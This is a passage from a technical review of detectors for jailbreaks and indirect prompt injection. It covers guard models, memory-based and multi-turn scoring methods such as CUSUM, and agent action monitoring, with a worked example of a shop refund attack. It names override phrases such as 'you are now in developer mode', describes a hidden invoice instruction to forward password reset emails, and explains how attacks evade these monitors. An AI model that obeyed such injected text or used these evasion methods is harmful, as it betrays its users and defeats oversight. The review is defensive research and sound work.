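This assumption is less likely to hold for subtle manipulation. The shop's accounts team took a week to notice the forbidden refund, and anyone who knew the trick could have used it in that time. Cutting training from a day to an hour would hardly have helped. The paper says that rapid response suits failures that each do little harm, because the defender has time to repair the guard before the damage grows. It therefore suits a few forbidden refunds, but it would come too late for a single reply that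 causes serious harm.

### Rules, embeddings or a fine-tuned guard

Besides fine-tuning, *Rapid Response* tested four cheaper ways to use the same examples. The simplest used regular expressions, which match particular words or character sequences. A language model wrote a pattern for each attack, with up to five tries if the pattern missed the attack or matched a harmless prompt. With one observed example per strategy, these patterns cut attack success more than 15-fold on the known strategies, but they did much worse on the unseen variants. A pattern can catch a template that many people paste with small changes. It would work poorly on the refund session, because customers also use every phrase the attacker used.

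Another method fed embeddings into logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each prompt $x$ a probability of being an attack:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \phi(x) + b)}}.$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Such a classifier is quick to train and run, and it can recognise a paraphrase that no pattern would match. But it performed considerably worse on the unseen variants. One likely reason is the mismatch Damianakis and Psounis pointed out between what a text means and how an attack works. Morse code and a shifted alphabet can both hide the same request by encoding it, but an ordinary embedding model may place the two texts far apart.

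The few-shot guard needs no training. For each new prompt, it finds the five most similar known attacks and adds them to the guard model's instructions as examples. The model can then use both the attacks' methods and their topics to classify the prompt. This approach held up better on the variants than patterns or embeddings did, but it depends on the search finding relevant examples.

The last method adds a defensive suffix to the user's prompt, such as a reminder to consider whether the request is ethical, without changing the guard. A language model revises the suffix until the target refuses the attack but still answers a harmless prompt. Before the researchers added any generated examples, this method beat both fine-tuning and regular expressions. Adding them improved it little, so fine-tuning overtook it.

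An operator can use more than one of these methods. A pattern can block exact copies within minutes while the fine-tuned guard is still in training. The few-shot guard suits an operator who cannot retrain the model. Any of these guards may miss part of a long conversation, because a guard can read only a limited amount of text. Llama Guard 2 is limited to 8,192 tokens, and the test system cut the middle out of anything longer. In a gradual attack, the missing part could contain the messages that show the escalation.

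### Detectors that remember past attacks

Some systems keep a store of attacks and consult it whenever a message arrives. They can learn a new attack by adding an entry, without retraining a model. Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, store hidden states, the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads. They use the state at the last token of the prompt, taken from the layer where stored attacks and harmless prompts differ most. For a new prompt with state $h(x)$, the system retrieves the most similar stored states and averages the attacks among them into $h^a$ and the harmless ones into $h^b$. It treats the prompt as an attack if

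$$\cos(h^a, h(x)) > \cos(h^b, h(x)).$$

This verdict is provisional. One agent then drafts a reply to the prompt, and a second agent checks whether the draft is harmful or refuses something harmless. They repeat this until the second agent accepts the draft, and the system adds selected results to its memory.

Leng and colleagues tested the system on five open models and six types of attack, with 850 attack prompts of each type. Average recall across the six types ranged from about 70% with Llama 2 7B to 93% with Mistral 7B, below the 98% detection accuracy claimed in the abstract. Requests translated into Zulu were the hardest to detect, and with two of the models the system caught only 19% of them.

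The paper also reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. These scores are almost exactly what the recall figures would give if the system never raised a false alarm, so they add no evidence about how it treats legitimate users. In other tests that included harmless prompts, Leng and colleagues describe false alarms as negligible but give no rate. They estimate that the system adds around ten seconds per query, although their throughput figure would fit a delay of about three seconds.

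It is unclear how much the memory contributed. With Llama 2 7B, the full system caught an average of 70% of attacks, about the same as the 71% that the drafting and reviewing agents caught without the memory check. The memory check alone caught 50%, and none of the attacks in Base64. When it was added to the agents, recall rose from 57% to 76% on PAIR but fell from 88% to 60% on Base64.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) stores about 2,400 known attack prompts, summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreaks, and about 900 replies from models that had been successfully attacked. An input check first finds the three stored prompts most similar to the new message. If they are not similar enough, a language model compares the message with the techniques in the summaries. If the message passes, an output check compares the main model's reply with the stored replies. When the output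 check catches an attack that the input check missed, the system saves the prompt as a candidate for the stored attack prompts.

The tests used more than 1,400 attack prompts against three older models, chosen for their weak built-in safety. The full system caught 93% to 94% of the attacks, while Llama Guard 4 caught 69% to 73%. The full system caught every attack built from fixed role-play templates, but only 70% to 77% of those from PAIR, which rewrites each prompt extensively. Many of the tested techniques were already in the system's stores, so the result mostly shows how well it recognises further examples of known techniques. The stored prompts included some made with PAIR, and the stored summaries covered the papers behind at least four of the tested attacks.

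The detector wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts written by ChatGPT, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. In one false alarm, a user playing a software engineer asked for a debugging exercise for interns. The closest stored "attack" was a role-play prompt called Coding Mentor, which also looks harmless. A mislabelled entry in the store can keep causing false alarms until someone removes it.

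The input check took 6.8 seconds on average and the output check another 3.6, so a customer with an ordinary question would wait over ten seconds longer for each reply. Chang and colleagues put the cost of both checks at about \$0.009 per query. If the shop's 100,000 daily sessions had six messages each, the checks would cost about \$5,400 a day. The shop could run them only on sessions that a faster guard flags, but it would then miss any attack that the faster guard doesn't flag.

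Feedback from the output check worked well for repetitive attacks. The input check started with no stored knowledge, and its recall rose from 3.3% to 80% after the system had processed about 90 attacks. But the input check can learn only from attacks that the output check catches. In a separate test on attacks that had drawn unsafe replies from one model, the input check missed 13.7%. The output check caught only 15.9% of those, so the system would never have stored about five in six of the missed attacks.

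Chang and colleagues also tried to evade the store by replacing words with synonyms until each prompt no longer resembled a stored one. Of 1,440 prompts, 16.1% got past the search for similar prompts, but only 3.3% also got past the comparison with known techniques. 1.4% went on to produce a successful jailbreak, compared with 4.9% of the original prompts. The rewriting may have damaged the attacks themselves. It also targeted only the similarity search, so an attacker who tried to defeat both checks might do better.

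### Why a new technique is missing from the store

Ming and colleagues object that a memory-based detector must encounter an attack before it can store it. Such a detector can still catch a new attack that resembles a stored one, and what counts as a resemblance depends on how attacks are stored. Stored wording matches copies, embeddings match texts on similar subjects, and written summaries match other uses of the same trick. In each case, the memory has no entry for a trick that nobody has recorded. Reading research papers, as GuardrailAgent does, lets an operator learn from attacks on other systems, but someone still has to discover and describe the technique first.

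A fine-tuned guard also learns from past attacks, but what it learns may apply to a wider range of new ones. Anthropic reports that training against one category of jailbreak can protect against different categories left out of training, which *Rapid Response* did not test.

Before the shop logged its first refund session, it would have had no similar example stored. Any alarm that evening would have had to be based on the conversation itself, perhaps when the customer cited an approval that the assistant had written one message earlier.

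## Scoring a conversation as it unfolds

A detector with no record of the refund trick can still check the session for signs of manipulation. After each message, it computes a few signals, combines them with those from earlier messages, and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. The signals are usually easy to compute but hard to interpret, because legitimate customers produce all of them too.

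### Signals in a single message

The most basic signal is a risk score for each message, which may come from a guard model, keyword rules or a small classifier. Such scores catch blunt attacks, and several other signals build on them. In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a language model rate each message from 1 to 5. The main source of false alarms in their tests was single words in harmless requests, such as "kill" in a programmer's question about killing a process. They tried several wordings of the rating instructions to correct this. With the best one, Qwen2.5-7B refused 12.4% of a standard set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 9.6% without the defence.

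Small error rates add up over a conversation. If a scorer wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of $n$ harmless messages is $1 - 0.98^n$, which is 11% for six messages and 33% for twenty. An operator who stops a session at the first flagged message would therefore stop about a third of harmless twenty-message sessions.

Scoring messages separately can also miss most attacks. Ma and colleagues applied two defences designed for single prompts to every message in a conversation with Qwen2.5-7B. Both kept the attack success rate below 5% against Tempest, which searches through many branching conversations. But 64% of X-Teaming attacks, in which several cooperating models plan the conversation, got past one defence, and 86% got past the other.

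Unlikely wording is another signal that needs only one message. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a reference language model finds the text hard to predict:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})\Bigr).$$

Here $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are the tokens of the message. A perplexity of 1,000 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,000 equally likely tokens. The measure works against attacks that append a computer-generated string of gibberish to a request. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, cite an earlier measurement in which nearly 90% of such strings scored above 1,000. But when they tested a perplexity filter on 100 jailbreak prompts written in ordinary prose, it detected none at any of five thresholds. A customer who pastes a product code or an error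 log may well trigger the filter by mistake.

### Signals in the sequence

To catch escalating attacks such as Crescendo, a detector can look for rising risk scores. Corll adds a bonus when the scores of at least three consecutive messages strictly increase. Ma and colleagues add a penalty when three consecutive scores do not fall. As written, their condition also penalizes a session whose score never changes, even if every message is harmless. Corll's stricter condition avoids this, but a single repeated score breaks the pattern. Under either rule, a student who moves from basic to advanced questions or a customer whose complaint becomes more specific can look like an attacker.

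Near-repetition is meant to catch an attacker who keeps resubmitting a refused request with small changes. Corll measures it by comparing the sets of three-word sequences, $T(a)$ and $T(b)$, in two consecutive user messages:

$$J(a,b) = \frac{|T(a) \cap T(b)|}{|T(a) \cup T(b)|}.$$

Two messages count as similar if $J$ exceeds 0.5. In a thirty-word message, changing one word in the middle typically leaves $J$ at 0.81, while changing four words spread through the text lowers it to 0.40. The rule therefore catches retries with minimal edits but can miss those with several scattered changes. It ignores messages shorter than 20 tokens and requires three similar pairs in a row, meaning four nearly identical messages.

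Corll's rule doesn't check whether the assistant refused anything, so someone who pastes the same long letter four times, asking for a different edit each time, would trigger it. The operator could count only repetitions that follow a refusal, since the log records refusals. This would exclude the letter writer, but a customer whom the guard has wrongly refused will also tend to try again, and those retries would count as evidence for another false alarm.

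Many attackers change their approach after a refusal. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on data that included 4,657 such conversations. In these, the attacker repeats the same harmful request in different forms, such as a bureaucratic formality, a hypothetical question or an emotional appeal. Matching three-word sequences would miss most such retries. Comparing meanings would catch more, but it would also match many ordinary follow-up questions.

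Persistence is the share of messages in a session that look even slightly suspicious. It catches steady pressure from someone who never sends a very risky message. It also catches people who enjoy role-play, who may tell the assistant who it is supposed to be in every message. The share falls each time the user sends something harmless, so an attacker can lower it with small talk.

The variety of techniques a user tries is a separate signal. Someone who claims an administrator's permission, then assigns the assistant a new persona, then asks it to remember an instruction for later is probably testing what works. But a novelist writing a scene with a commanding officer might use some of the same phrases, and a teacher explaining prompt attacks could quote all of them in one message.

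### Signals in the replies

The assistant's replies can show that an attack is working even if every request looks innocent. The operator can plant a canary, a unique string with no other purpose, in the system prompt. If the string appears in a reply, the assistant has leaked its instructions. The operator can also search replies for passwords or measure how much of the protected text they repeat. An exact search misses a password that the assistant spells backwards. Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, suggest using a second model to recognise sensitive text in replies, but they evaluated this only in simulation.

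Protected text can also appear in a good answer. The shop's instructions contain the thirty-day rule, and a customer who asks about returns should hear it. The operator therefore has to mark which parts of the instructions are secret. Even then, a leak does not prove that the user was attacking, as the Gandalf tests showed.

A check that waits for a leak has little or no lead time. Ma and colleagues instead check some replies after sending them and use the result to judge the next message. Their score for message $i$ is

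$$F_i = R_i + \Bigl(1 - \frac{R_i - 1}{4}\Bigr)\,\Omega_{i-1},$$

where $R_i$ is the rating from 1 to 5. The term $\Omega_{i-1}$ is zero unless the conversation so far looked malicious or the last reply looked as if it might help an attack. It counts in full when the new message looks harmless, and not at all when the message already has the highest rating. In the refund session, the assistant drafts the approval in reply to the fourth message. A check that recognised the danger would raise the score of the fifth message, before the payment.

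With Qwen2.5-7B, this defence reduced the success rate of X-Teaming from 100% to 4.0% on one set of harmful tasks and from 98% to 1.3% on another. It did not detect over 70% of the multi-turn attacks until the second message or later, as expected if early messages contain little evidence. Once the system refuses a message, it refuses everything else in the session, so one mistaken refusal prevents a legitimate user from continuing the conversation.

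### The Peak + Accumulation formula

Corll shows that averaging the message scores fails because the average does not rise when an attacker keeps sending messages with the same score. If every message scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 no matter how many messages there are, so an attacker could continue at that level forever without triggering an alarm set at 0.7. This is true of any weighted average, including one that gives recent messages more weight.

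Peak + Accumulation, which Corll published in March 2026, adds the signals instead. It first searches each user message or tool result for phrases in several categories:

| Category | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Role confusion | 0.5 | "you are now in developer mode" |
| Instruction seeding | 0.4 | "remember this for later" |
| Deferred authority | 0.3 | "admin said it was ok" |
| Escalation probing | 0.3 | "can you try to bypass" |
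| Repetition | 0.2 | Detected by comparing messages |

A message's score $s_i$ is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, up to a maximum of 1. With the default settings, the score for the conversation is

$$S = \min\Bigl(1,\ \max_i s_i + 0.45\,\frac{m}{n} + 0.15\max(0, c-1) + 0.2E + 0.7D\Bigr).$$

Of the $n$ messages, $m$ match at least one category, and $c$ is the number of different categories matched. $E$ is 1 if the scores are rising by Corll's rule, and $D$ is 1 if the user has sent the four near-identical messages described above. Otherwise, each is 0. The system blocks the request if $S$ is at least 0.7.

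Four messages that each score 0.5 in the same category now give $0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95$ and trigger an alarm. The last message in the refund session might match the deferred-authority patterns, because the customer cites an approval, but one match in six messages gives only $0.3 + 0.45/6 = 0.375$, which does not trigger an alarm.

The default settings can also block harmless users. The repetition bonus equals the threshold, although Corll describes it as close to the threshold, so the letter writer would be blocked without using any suspicious phrases. A person who says hello and then asks the assistant to play a character could score $0.5 + 0.225 = 0.725$, which is also enough. The real harmless conversations in Corll's test all contained at least three user messages, so the test may understate this problem.

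In the test that gave the formula its recall of 90.8% and false-positive rate of 1.2%, all 121 false alarms came from real ChatGPT conversations, including role-play, creative writing and discussions of what AI systems can do. Of the 54 missed attacks, 39 used only the phrases with a weight of 0.3, and too few of their messages matched. The other 15 began with harmless messages, which lowered the share of suspicious ones.

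These figures depend heavily on how Corll built the test. Recall jumped from 77.4% to 89.8% when the persistence factor rose from 0.375 to 0.4, because a conversation in which every message scores 0.3 reaches the threshold of 0.7 once the factor is 0.4. Many of the synthetic attacks repeated one category throughout, so they crossed the threshold together. Real attackers are unlikely to be so uniform. The final test may also not have been separate from tuning, although Corll says it used conversations set aside for it. The tuning results cover the same numbers of attacks and harmless conversations and give the same error rates at the chosen setting.

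The method's main advantage is that it takes microseconds and needs no model. Corll estimates that calling another language model would add 100 to 500 milliseconds to each request. The method could work as a first check for known phrases in a system that also has a better detector for attacks written in ordinary language.

### Accumulating weak evidence with CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for detecting when a series of measurements has shifted. It keeps a running total that rises when a measurement is higher than usual and falls when it is lower. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, use it to detect jailbreaks that develop over several messages. After each user message, a small network reads the internal state of the language model and produces a risk score $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The detector then computes

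$$L_t = \ln\frac{r_t}{1-r_t}, \qquad G_t = \max(0,\ G_{t-1} + L_t - k), \qquad G_0 = 0,$$

and raises an alarm when $G_t \geq A$. The first formula, called the logit, turns the risk score into log-odds, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and lower risks become negative. The constant $k$ sets the level at which a message leaves the total unchanged.

For example, let $k = -2.2$, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.10, and $A = 5$. The table compares an attack that escalates slowly with a harmless session that contains one alarming message.

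| Message | Attack: $r_t$ | $L_t - k$ | $G_t$ | Harmless: $r_t$ | $L_t - k$ | $G_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.74 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.74 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.05 | −0.74 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.35 | 2.17 | 0.60 | 2.61 | 2.61 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 1.58 | 3.75 | 0.05 | −0.74 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.79 | **5.54** | 0.05 | −0.74 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 2.00 | 7.54 | 0.05 | −0.74 | 0.37 |

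The attack triggers an alarm at the fifth message, although none of its messages reaches a risk of 0.5. If these were the scores of the refund session, the shop would have one message to spare before the payment. A filter that blocked single messages above 0.5 would instead stop the harmless session and let the attack through. With these settings, CUSUM also triggers an alarm immediately if a single message scores 0.95.

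Yan and colleagues also try to raise the alarm before the total reaches $A$. When the total gets close, a second small network simulates sixteen three-message continuations of the conversation, eight with user messages drawn from known attacks and eight with harmless ones. If the attack messages would push the total much higher than the harmless ones, the detector raises the alarm early.

On the main benchmark of about 30,000 attack conversations, the full system had a recall of 88.7% and a false-positive rate of 7.9%. Without CUSUM to accumulate evidence, recall rose to 93.8% and alarms came slightly earlier, but the false-positive rate rose to 13.8%. A false-positive rate of 7.9% would still mean almost 7,900 false alarms a day at the shop. The rate might be lower there, because Yan and colleagues had a language model write harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks, which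 makes them harder to distinguish from attacks than ordinary traffic is.

The reported lead time also depends on when an attack counts as successful. Alarms came 1.11 messages early on average if success meant that at least two of three safety classifiers flagged a reply as harmful. If one classifier was enough, alarms came 1.53 messages late. A system that must prevent even a partly harmful reply would benefit much less from this detector.

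### How a long harmless conversation triggers an alarm

Yan and colleagues set $k$ to the average log-odds of harmless conversations and expect the total to stay near zero in such conversations. This is reasonable for short conversations. In a long one, the total has no steady tendency to fall, so chance variation can eventually carry it over any threshold.

In a harmless session, each message might be equally likely to raise or lower the total by 1. These changes cancel on average, but the total cannot go below zero, so a reassuring message has no effect when the total is already zero, while a slightly worrying one still raises it. With a threshold of 5, such a session sets off an alarm after an average of 30 messages, even though the user's behaviour has not changed.

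The remedy is to set $k$ between the harmless average and the average during an attack, so that the total tends to fall in harmless conversations and rise during attacks. In the same example, raising $k$ by 0.5 changes the steps to +0.5 and −1.5, and the average time to a false alarm grows from 30 messages to about 1,400. But a higher $k$ also slows detection. Raising it from $-2.2$ to $-1.7$ delays the alarm for the attack in the table from the fifth message to the sixth, when the refund is about to go out.

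The conversations in Yan and colleagues' main benchmark average about five messages, so their results may not reveal the problem. The shop could check by running the detector on its longest legitimate sessions and plotting the alarm rate against the number of messages.

### Learning the pattern from whole conversations

The formulas above specify in advance which patterns matter, but a detector can instead learn them from labelled conversations. Message order is useful evidence. When Yan and colleagues shuffled the messages, their model's AUC fell from 0.908 to 0.633.

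Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, use a fairly simple learned detector. They fine-tune a text encoder to place harmful inputs close together and far from harmless ones. They then divide the examples of each class into clusters and keep the centre of each cluster as a prototype. For a new input, the detector measures the distance $d_h$ to the nearest harmful prototype and the distance $d_b$ to the nearest harmless one, and computes

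$$p(\text{harmful}) = \frac{e^{-d_h/T}}{e^{-d_h/T} + e^{-d_b/T}}.$$

The constant $T$ controls how sharply the probability changes with distance.

To test the value of context, Qiu and Li used a dataset in which attackers agree on a substitution code with the model over several messages and then use it to ask for something harmful. They counted a conversation as flagged if the detector flagged it at any point. When the detector read each message alone, it flagged 51.2% of the harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of the attacks. Reading all the user's messages so far reduced these figures to 22.0% and 4.2%. This dataset may show an unusually large benefit from context, because a message in code means little without the earlier message that explains the code. About half of the harmless conversations contained harmful-sounding words, which makes false alarms more likely.

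For comparison, Qiu and Li trained an ordinary classifier on the same encoder. It flagged every conversation, harmful or not, even though it had been more accurate than the prototype detector on complete prompts. They had chosen its threshold using complete prompts and then applied it to unfinished conversations. A live detector has to score conversations before they are finished, so its developers need to set its threshold on conversations cut off at different points.

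The prototype detector also transferred poorly between datasets. Qiu and Li trained it on each of four datasets and tested it on the other three. On average across the twelve combinations, it missed 26% of harmful inputs and flagged 33% of harmless ones. A shop that bought a ready-made detector like this would need to retrain it on its own conversations.

Hu and colleagues, who work at the security company Zscaler, built a larger detector with two levels. The first level encodes each message separately and keeps both a summary and the details of individual words. The second level reads the summaries in order and can look back at particular words. This takes much less computation than comparing every word in a conversation with every other. The detector reads at most 256 tokens of each message and only the most recent 24 messages, so it can miss the beginning of a long conversation.

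Hu and colleagues trained it on 98,626 conversations and tested it on another 14,038, of which 42% were attacks. It had a recall of 92.1%, a false-positive rate of 2.8% and an F1 score of 0.94. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the general-purpose models they compared it with, had a recall of 78.3% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%. To find out whether reading the summaries in order mattered, they replaced the second level with a plain average of the message summaries. Recall dropped to 75.6% and the false-positive rate rose to 4.6%.

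The comparison favours the specialised detector, because its training data and the test data included many of the same attack strategies, and harmless conversations from several of the same collections. Hu and colleagues removed duplicates, but similar examples could remain. If the detector's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, its precision would fall from 95.9% in the test to roughly 6% at the shop, where it would raise about 184 correct alarms and 2,800 false ones a day.

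It is also unclear how much warning the detector gives. Hu and colleagues describe how to run it after every message, but they tested it on conversations missing only the final reply. In their training data, a conversation counts as an attack if a reply contains harmful content. An approval for a late refund would not count, so the shop would have to add its own examples to teach the detector to recognise the refund session.

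### An audit in which CUSUM missed most attacks

Pratap and colleagues tested CUSUM on jailbreaks that split a harmful request over four polite messages. They ran 6,000 conversations, 1,000 with each of six open models. The monitor they audited comes from earlier research, where it had a reported success rate of 93% on a different set of split-up attacks. The earlier researchers did not specify how to add up evidence across messages, so Pratap and colleagues added CUSUM.

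The monitor flagged 306 of the 2,526 conversations in which the jailbreak succeeded, a recall of 12.1%. It also flagged 523 of the 3,474 in which the jailbreak failed, which Pratap and colleagues report as a false-positive rate of 15.1%. Alarms were therefore slightly more common when the attack failed than when it succeeded. Alarm rates also did not track how vulnerable each model was. The attacks succeeded in 75.7% of conversations with DeepSeek-r1 and 21.0% of those with Gemma 4, yet the monitor flagged Gemma's conversations about twice as often.

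All 6,000 conversations appear to have been attacks, so the false positives were probably alarms raised on people who were attacking and failed. If the labels followed intent instead of outcome, those alarms would be correct, and recall would be 829 out of 6,000, or 13.8%. The audit therefore gives strong evidence that the monitor missed attacks, but hardly any about how it would treat legitimate users.

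CUSUM is mathematically guaranteed to perform well in one respect: no other rule with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay, at least when false alarms are rare. The guarantee assumes that the total tends to fall during harmless conversations and rise once an attack begins. In the audit, the total did not tend to rise, because each message was polite enough to score like a harmless one. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because harmless conversations would have crossed it just as easily.

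Pratap and colleagues' result is compatible with the better one from Yan and colleagues. Yan and colleagues trained and tested their scorer on the same collections of attacks, and it read the conversation up to the current message. In the audit, Pratap and colleagues used a keyword scorer for half of the conversations and a language model for the other half, but they report only the combined results. The language model may have done much better than the keywords or no better at all. Four messages also leave little time for weak evidence to accumulate, since even the escalating attack in the worked example needed five.

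### What more context can repair

The obvious fix is to give the scorer more of the conversation, which helps when the evidence lies in how messages relate to one another. Both the prototype detector and the monitor that Pramod and colleagues tested on decomposition attacks missed fewer attacks when they read more of the conversation. For the refund session, the scorer would also have to read the assistant's replies, since one of them contains the planted approval.

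Adding context can also make CUSUM count the same evidence repeatedly, because when each score reflects the whole conversation, one worrying message may raise every later score. If the risk in the table's harmless session settled at 0.15 after the spike instead of returning to 0.05, each later message would add about 0.47 to the total, and the alarm would go off six messages after the spike. An operator who scores whole conversations may do better to apply a threshold to the latest score, or to recalibrate $k$ and $A$ on the new scores, than to reuse settings chosen for messages scored separately.

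A language model that reads the whole conversation could also be misled by text planted in it, as happened with the poisoned logs. Pratap and colleagues raise this possibility but did not measure it.

In many split-up attacks, the purpose becomes clear only with the final request, so even a scorer that sees the whole conversation can at best block the last reply. More context also cannot separate an attacker from a legitimate user who has exactly the same conversation. A student and an attacker might both ask what nitric acid is used for, then ask the same follow-up questions. If neither conversation reveals a purpose, the scorer has to treat them alike unless it has evidence from outside the session, such as what the same account asked the day before.

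## Watching an agent's actions when the attack is hidden in a document

An account's past requests help detect an attack only if the attacker uses an account. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker may just send the shop an email. Suppose a clerk in the shop's accounts team has an assistant that can read mail, open attachments and send messages. She asks it to summarise a courier's invoice. White text on the last page instructs any assistant reading it to search the mailbox for password reset emails and forward them to an outside address.

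If a clerk opens an invoice with an attack hidden in it, an actor profile would attribute the attack to her. Suspending her account would leave the invoice in place for the next colleague who opens it. The defender can instead profile the source of the content and the behaviour of the agent that reads it.

### Tracing an action back to its source

An operator can check for hidden attacks by running a guard model on everything the agent reads. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured how often such detectors flag harmless tool results. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of tool results in one agent benchmark and 66.9% in another. In the first benchmark, its alarms would have stopped 69.1% of tasks. The flagged results contained no instructions, and a typical one was a password confirmation. Other detectors flagged under 1% in both benchmarks, but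 a detector that never flagged anything would also score under 1%, so the operator also needs to know their recall, the share of attacks they catch.

Another approach tracks where the agent gets the values it uses. In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) separate trusted sources, such as the user's contacts, from untrusted ones, such as incoming mail, which outsiders can write. For each value the agent passes to a tool, their system records whether it came from the user's request, a trusted source or an untrusted one. They argue that an injected action always uses at least one value from an untrusted source, however the attacker words the instruction. In their tests, the system blocked 90.8% to 92.3% of attacks across three styles of wording.

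Legitimate actions also use untrusted values. For example, an assistant asked to pay a bill has to take the amount from the bill. The system also relies on the agent to report where each value came from. Sequeira and Iqbal check some of these reports against the source text, but acknowledge that a manipulated agent could still give false reports without being caught.

Their system rates sources by type. An operator could also keep a history for each sender, website and document, using the addresses and hashes already in the log. If the assistant behaves oddly for three clerks after opening the same file, the file is the likely cause. This history would not help against a new sender, or against an attacker who takes over a trusted supplier's mailbox.

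### Building a baseline of the agent's behaviour

Security teams already build baselines for people and machines, and *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes two standard methods for doing so. The first summarises each hour of activity, including the number of refused actions, the destinations contacted, the amount of data moved and the share of events outside working hours. It raises an alarm if the hour looks more unusual than 99.5% of those in the training data. The second learns the order of events and raises an alarm when the next event is not among the ten most likely to follow the previous two. It catches unusual sequences but produces many alerts.

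A behavioural profile of an agent records its tool calls. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds a baseline from each call's input, output and position in the sequence. It infers from normal runs which tools come first and which can run in either order, then splits the runs into short standard sequences. A language model summarises the conditions under which each sequence occurs. For example, a clinic's assistant sends patients with knee or arm pain to orthopaedics. A new run triggers an alarm if it contains an unknown sequence or a familiar one under the wrong conditions, as when the agent sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

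Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for the clinic and the same numbers for a company's purchasing assistant. Half of the abnormal runs contained an unknown sequence, and the other half followed a familiar sequence with the wrong content. With DeepSeek-V3, the detector had a recall of 96.3% and a precision of 96.7% for the clinic, and 93.3% and 93.0% for purchasing. The published accuracy figures imply that the test used 300 of the normal runs each time and that the false-positive rates were about 3% and 7%. With the smaller model Gemma 3 27B, recall for the clinic was still 93.3%, but the false-positive rate was about 36%. The abnormal runs came from altered user requests as well as altered tool results, so only some of them resemble indirect injections.

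Liu and colleagues also tested the detector during a red-team exercise at a technology company, where it caught 132 of 140 runs with abnormal sequences. In one attack, the red team hid instructions in a configuration file in a public code repository. An agent that looked for software vulnerabilities read the file, wrote its report before running the usual check, and then ran a script that opened an outside connection. The file contained no obviously malicious text, but the order of the agent's calls and the content of one call departed from the baseline. Liu and colleagues give no false-positive rate for this exercise.

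The baseline needs the content of the calls because many attacks leave the sequence of calls unchanged. An agent may often read a file and then send an email, so the operator needs to know whether the file's contents went into the email. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, links two calls when text from the result of one appears in the input of the other. In Zavrak's test, a detector given only tool names, hashed inputs and result lengths had an AUC of about 0.64, and adding the text of the inputs and results raised it to 0.89. The normal runs came from eight models and the attacked runs from only one, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise that model's writing.

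An agent also has more than one normal way of working. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) represents each run as a graph of steps and the links between them, then converts the graph into a vector. Like Qiu and Li's prototype detector, it measures the vector's distance from the nearest cluster centre, but its 150 centres are drawn only from normal runs. With a single centre instead, recall fell from 94.8% to 65.6%. The full detector flagged 0.89% of normal runs. Its recall was 82.7% on a varied collection of unsafe runs, but only 74% on the 77 indirect injections in that collection, because those runs closely resembled normal work. The low false-positive rate may not carry over to a real system. The normal runs came from simulated households, science experiments and shops, while the unsafe runs came from other collections, so the detector may partly have learned to tell the collections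 apart.

### Scoring an action against the user's request

A baseline measures how often the agent takes an action, which may have little to do with what this user wanted. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) first tried to detect unusual runs by averaging the vectors of all their steps. This gave an F1 score below 0.70, because averaging made one bad step hard to distinguish from the normal ones. The paper then trained an encoder to place each task close to the actions that fulfil it and measured the similarity between the two, which raised the score to about 0.82.

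Meta's AlignmentCheck uses a language model for the comparison. The model receives the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and judges whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. It does not read the documents that the agent has read, so hidden text in an invoice cannot address it directly. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, score each run by its most suspicious step:

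$$f = \max_t\, P(\text{action } a_t \text{ departs from the request} \mid \text{request}, a_1, \ldots, a_t).$$

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, AlignmentCheck had an AUC of 0.93 with Llama 3.3 70B. Its standard rule, which flags a run if any step looks wrong, caught 90.0% of hijacked runs and flagged 17.3% of normal ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 88.3% and flagged 3.8%. But on a second benchmark, AgentDrift, where about a quarter of the legitimate runs were deliberately difficult cases, the Claude version flagged 31.3% of legitimate runs. The shop could not predict its false-positive rate from either result.

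Detectors trained on examples transferred much worse. Abbasi and colleagues trained several on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, where none did better than chance. One was their own version of a detector for which *DriftNet* (Pinjari, 2026) reported an F1 score of 0.983 on AgentDrift. High scores within one benchmark can come from quirks in the data. In AgentDojo, for instance, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no normal run.

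New tools also caused false positives. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all tool names from a detector that learns call sequences, its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Hiding some names at random during training kept the rate between about 5% and 7%. A shop that regularly connects its assistant to new tools would need a similar precaution.

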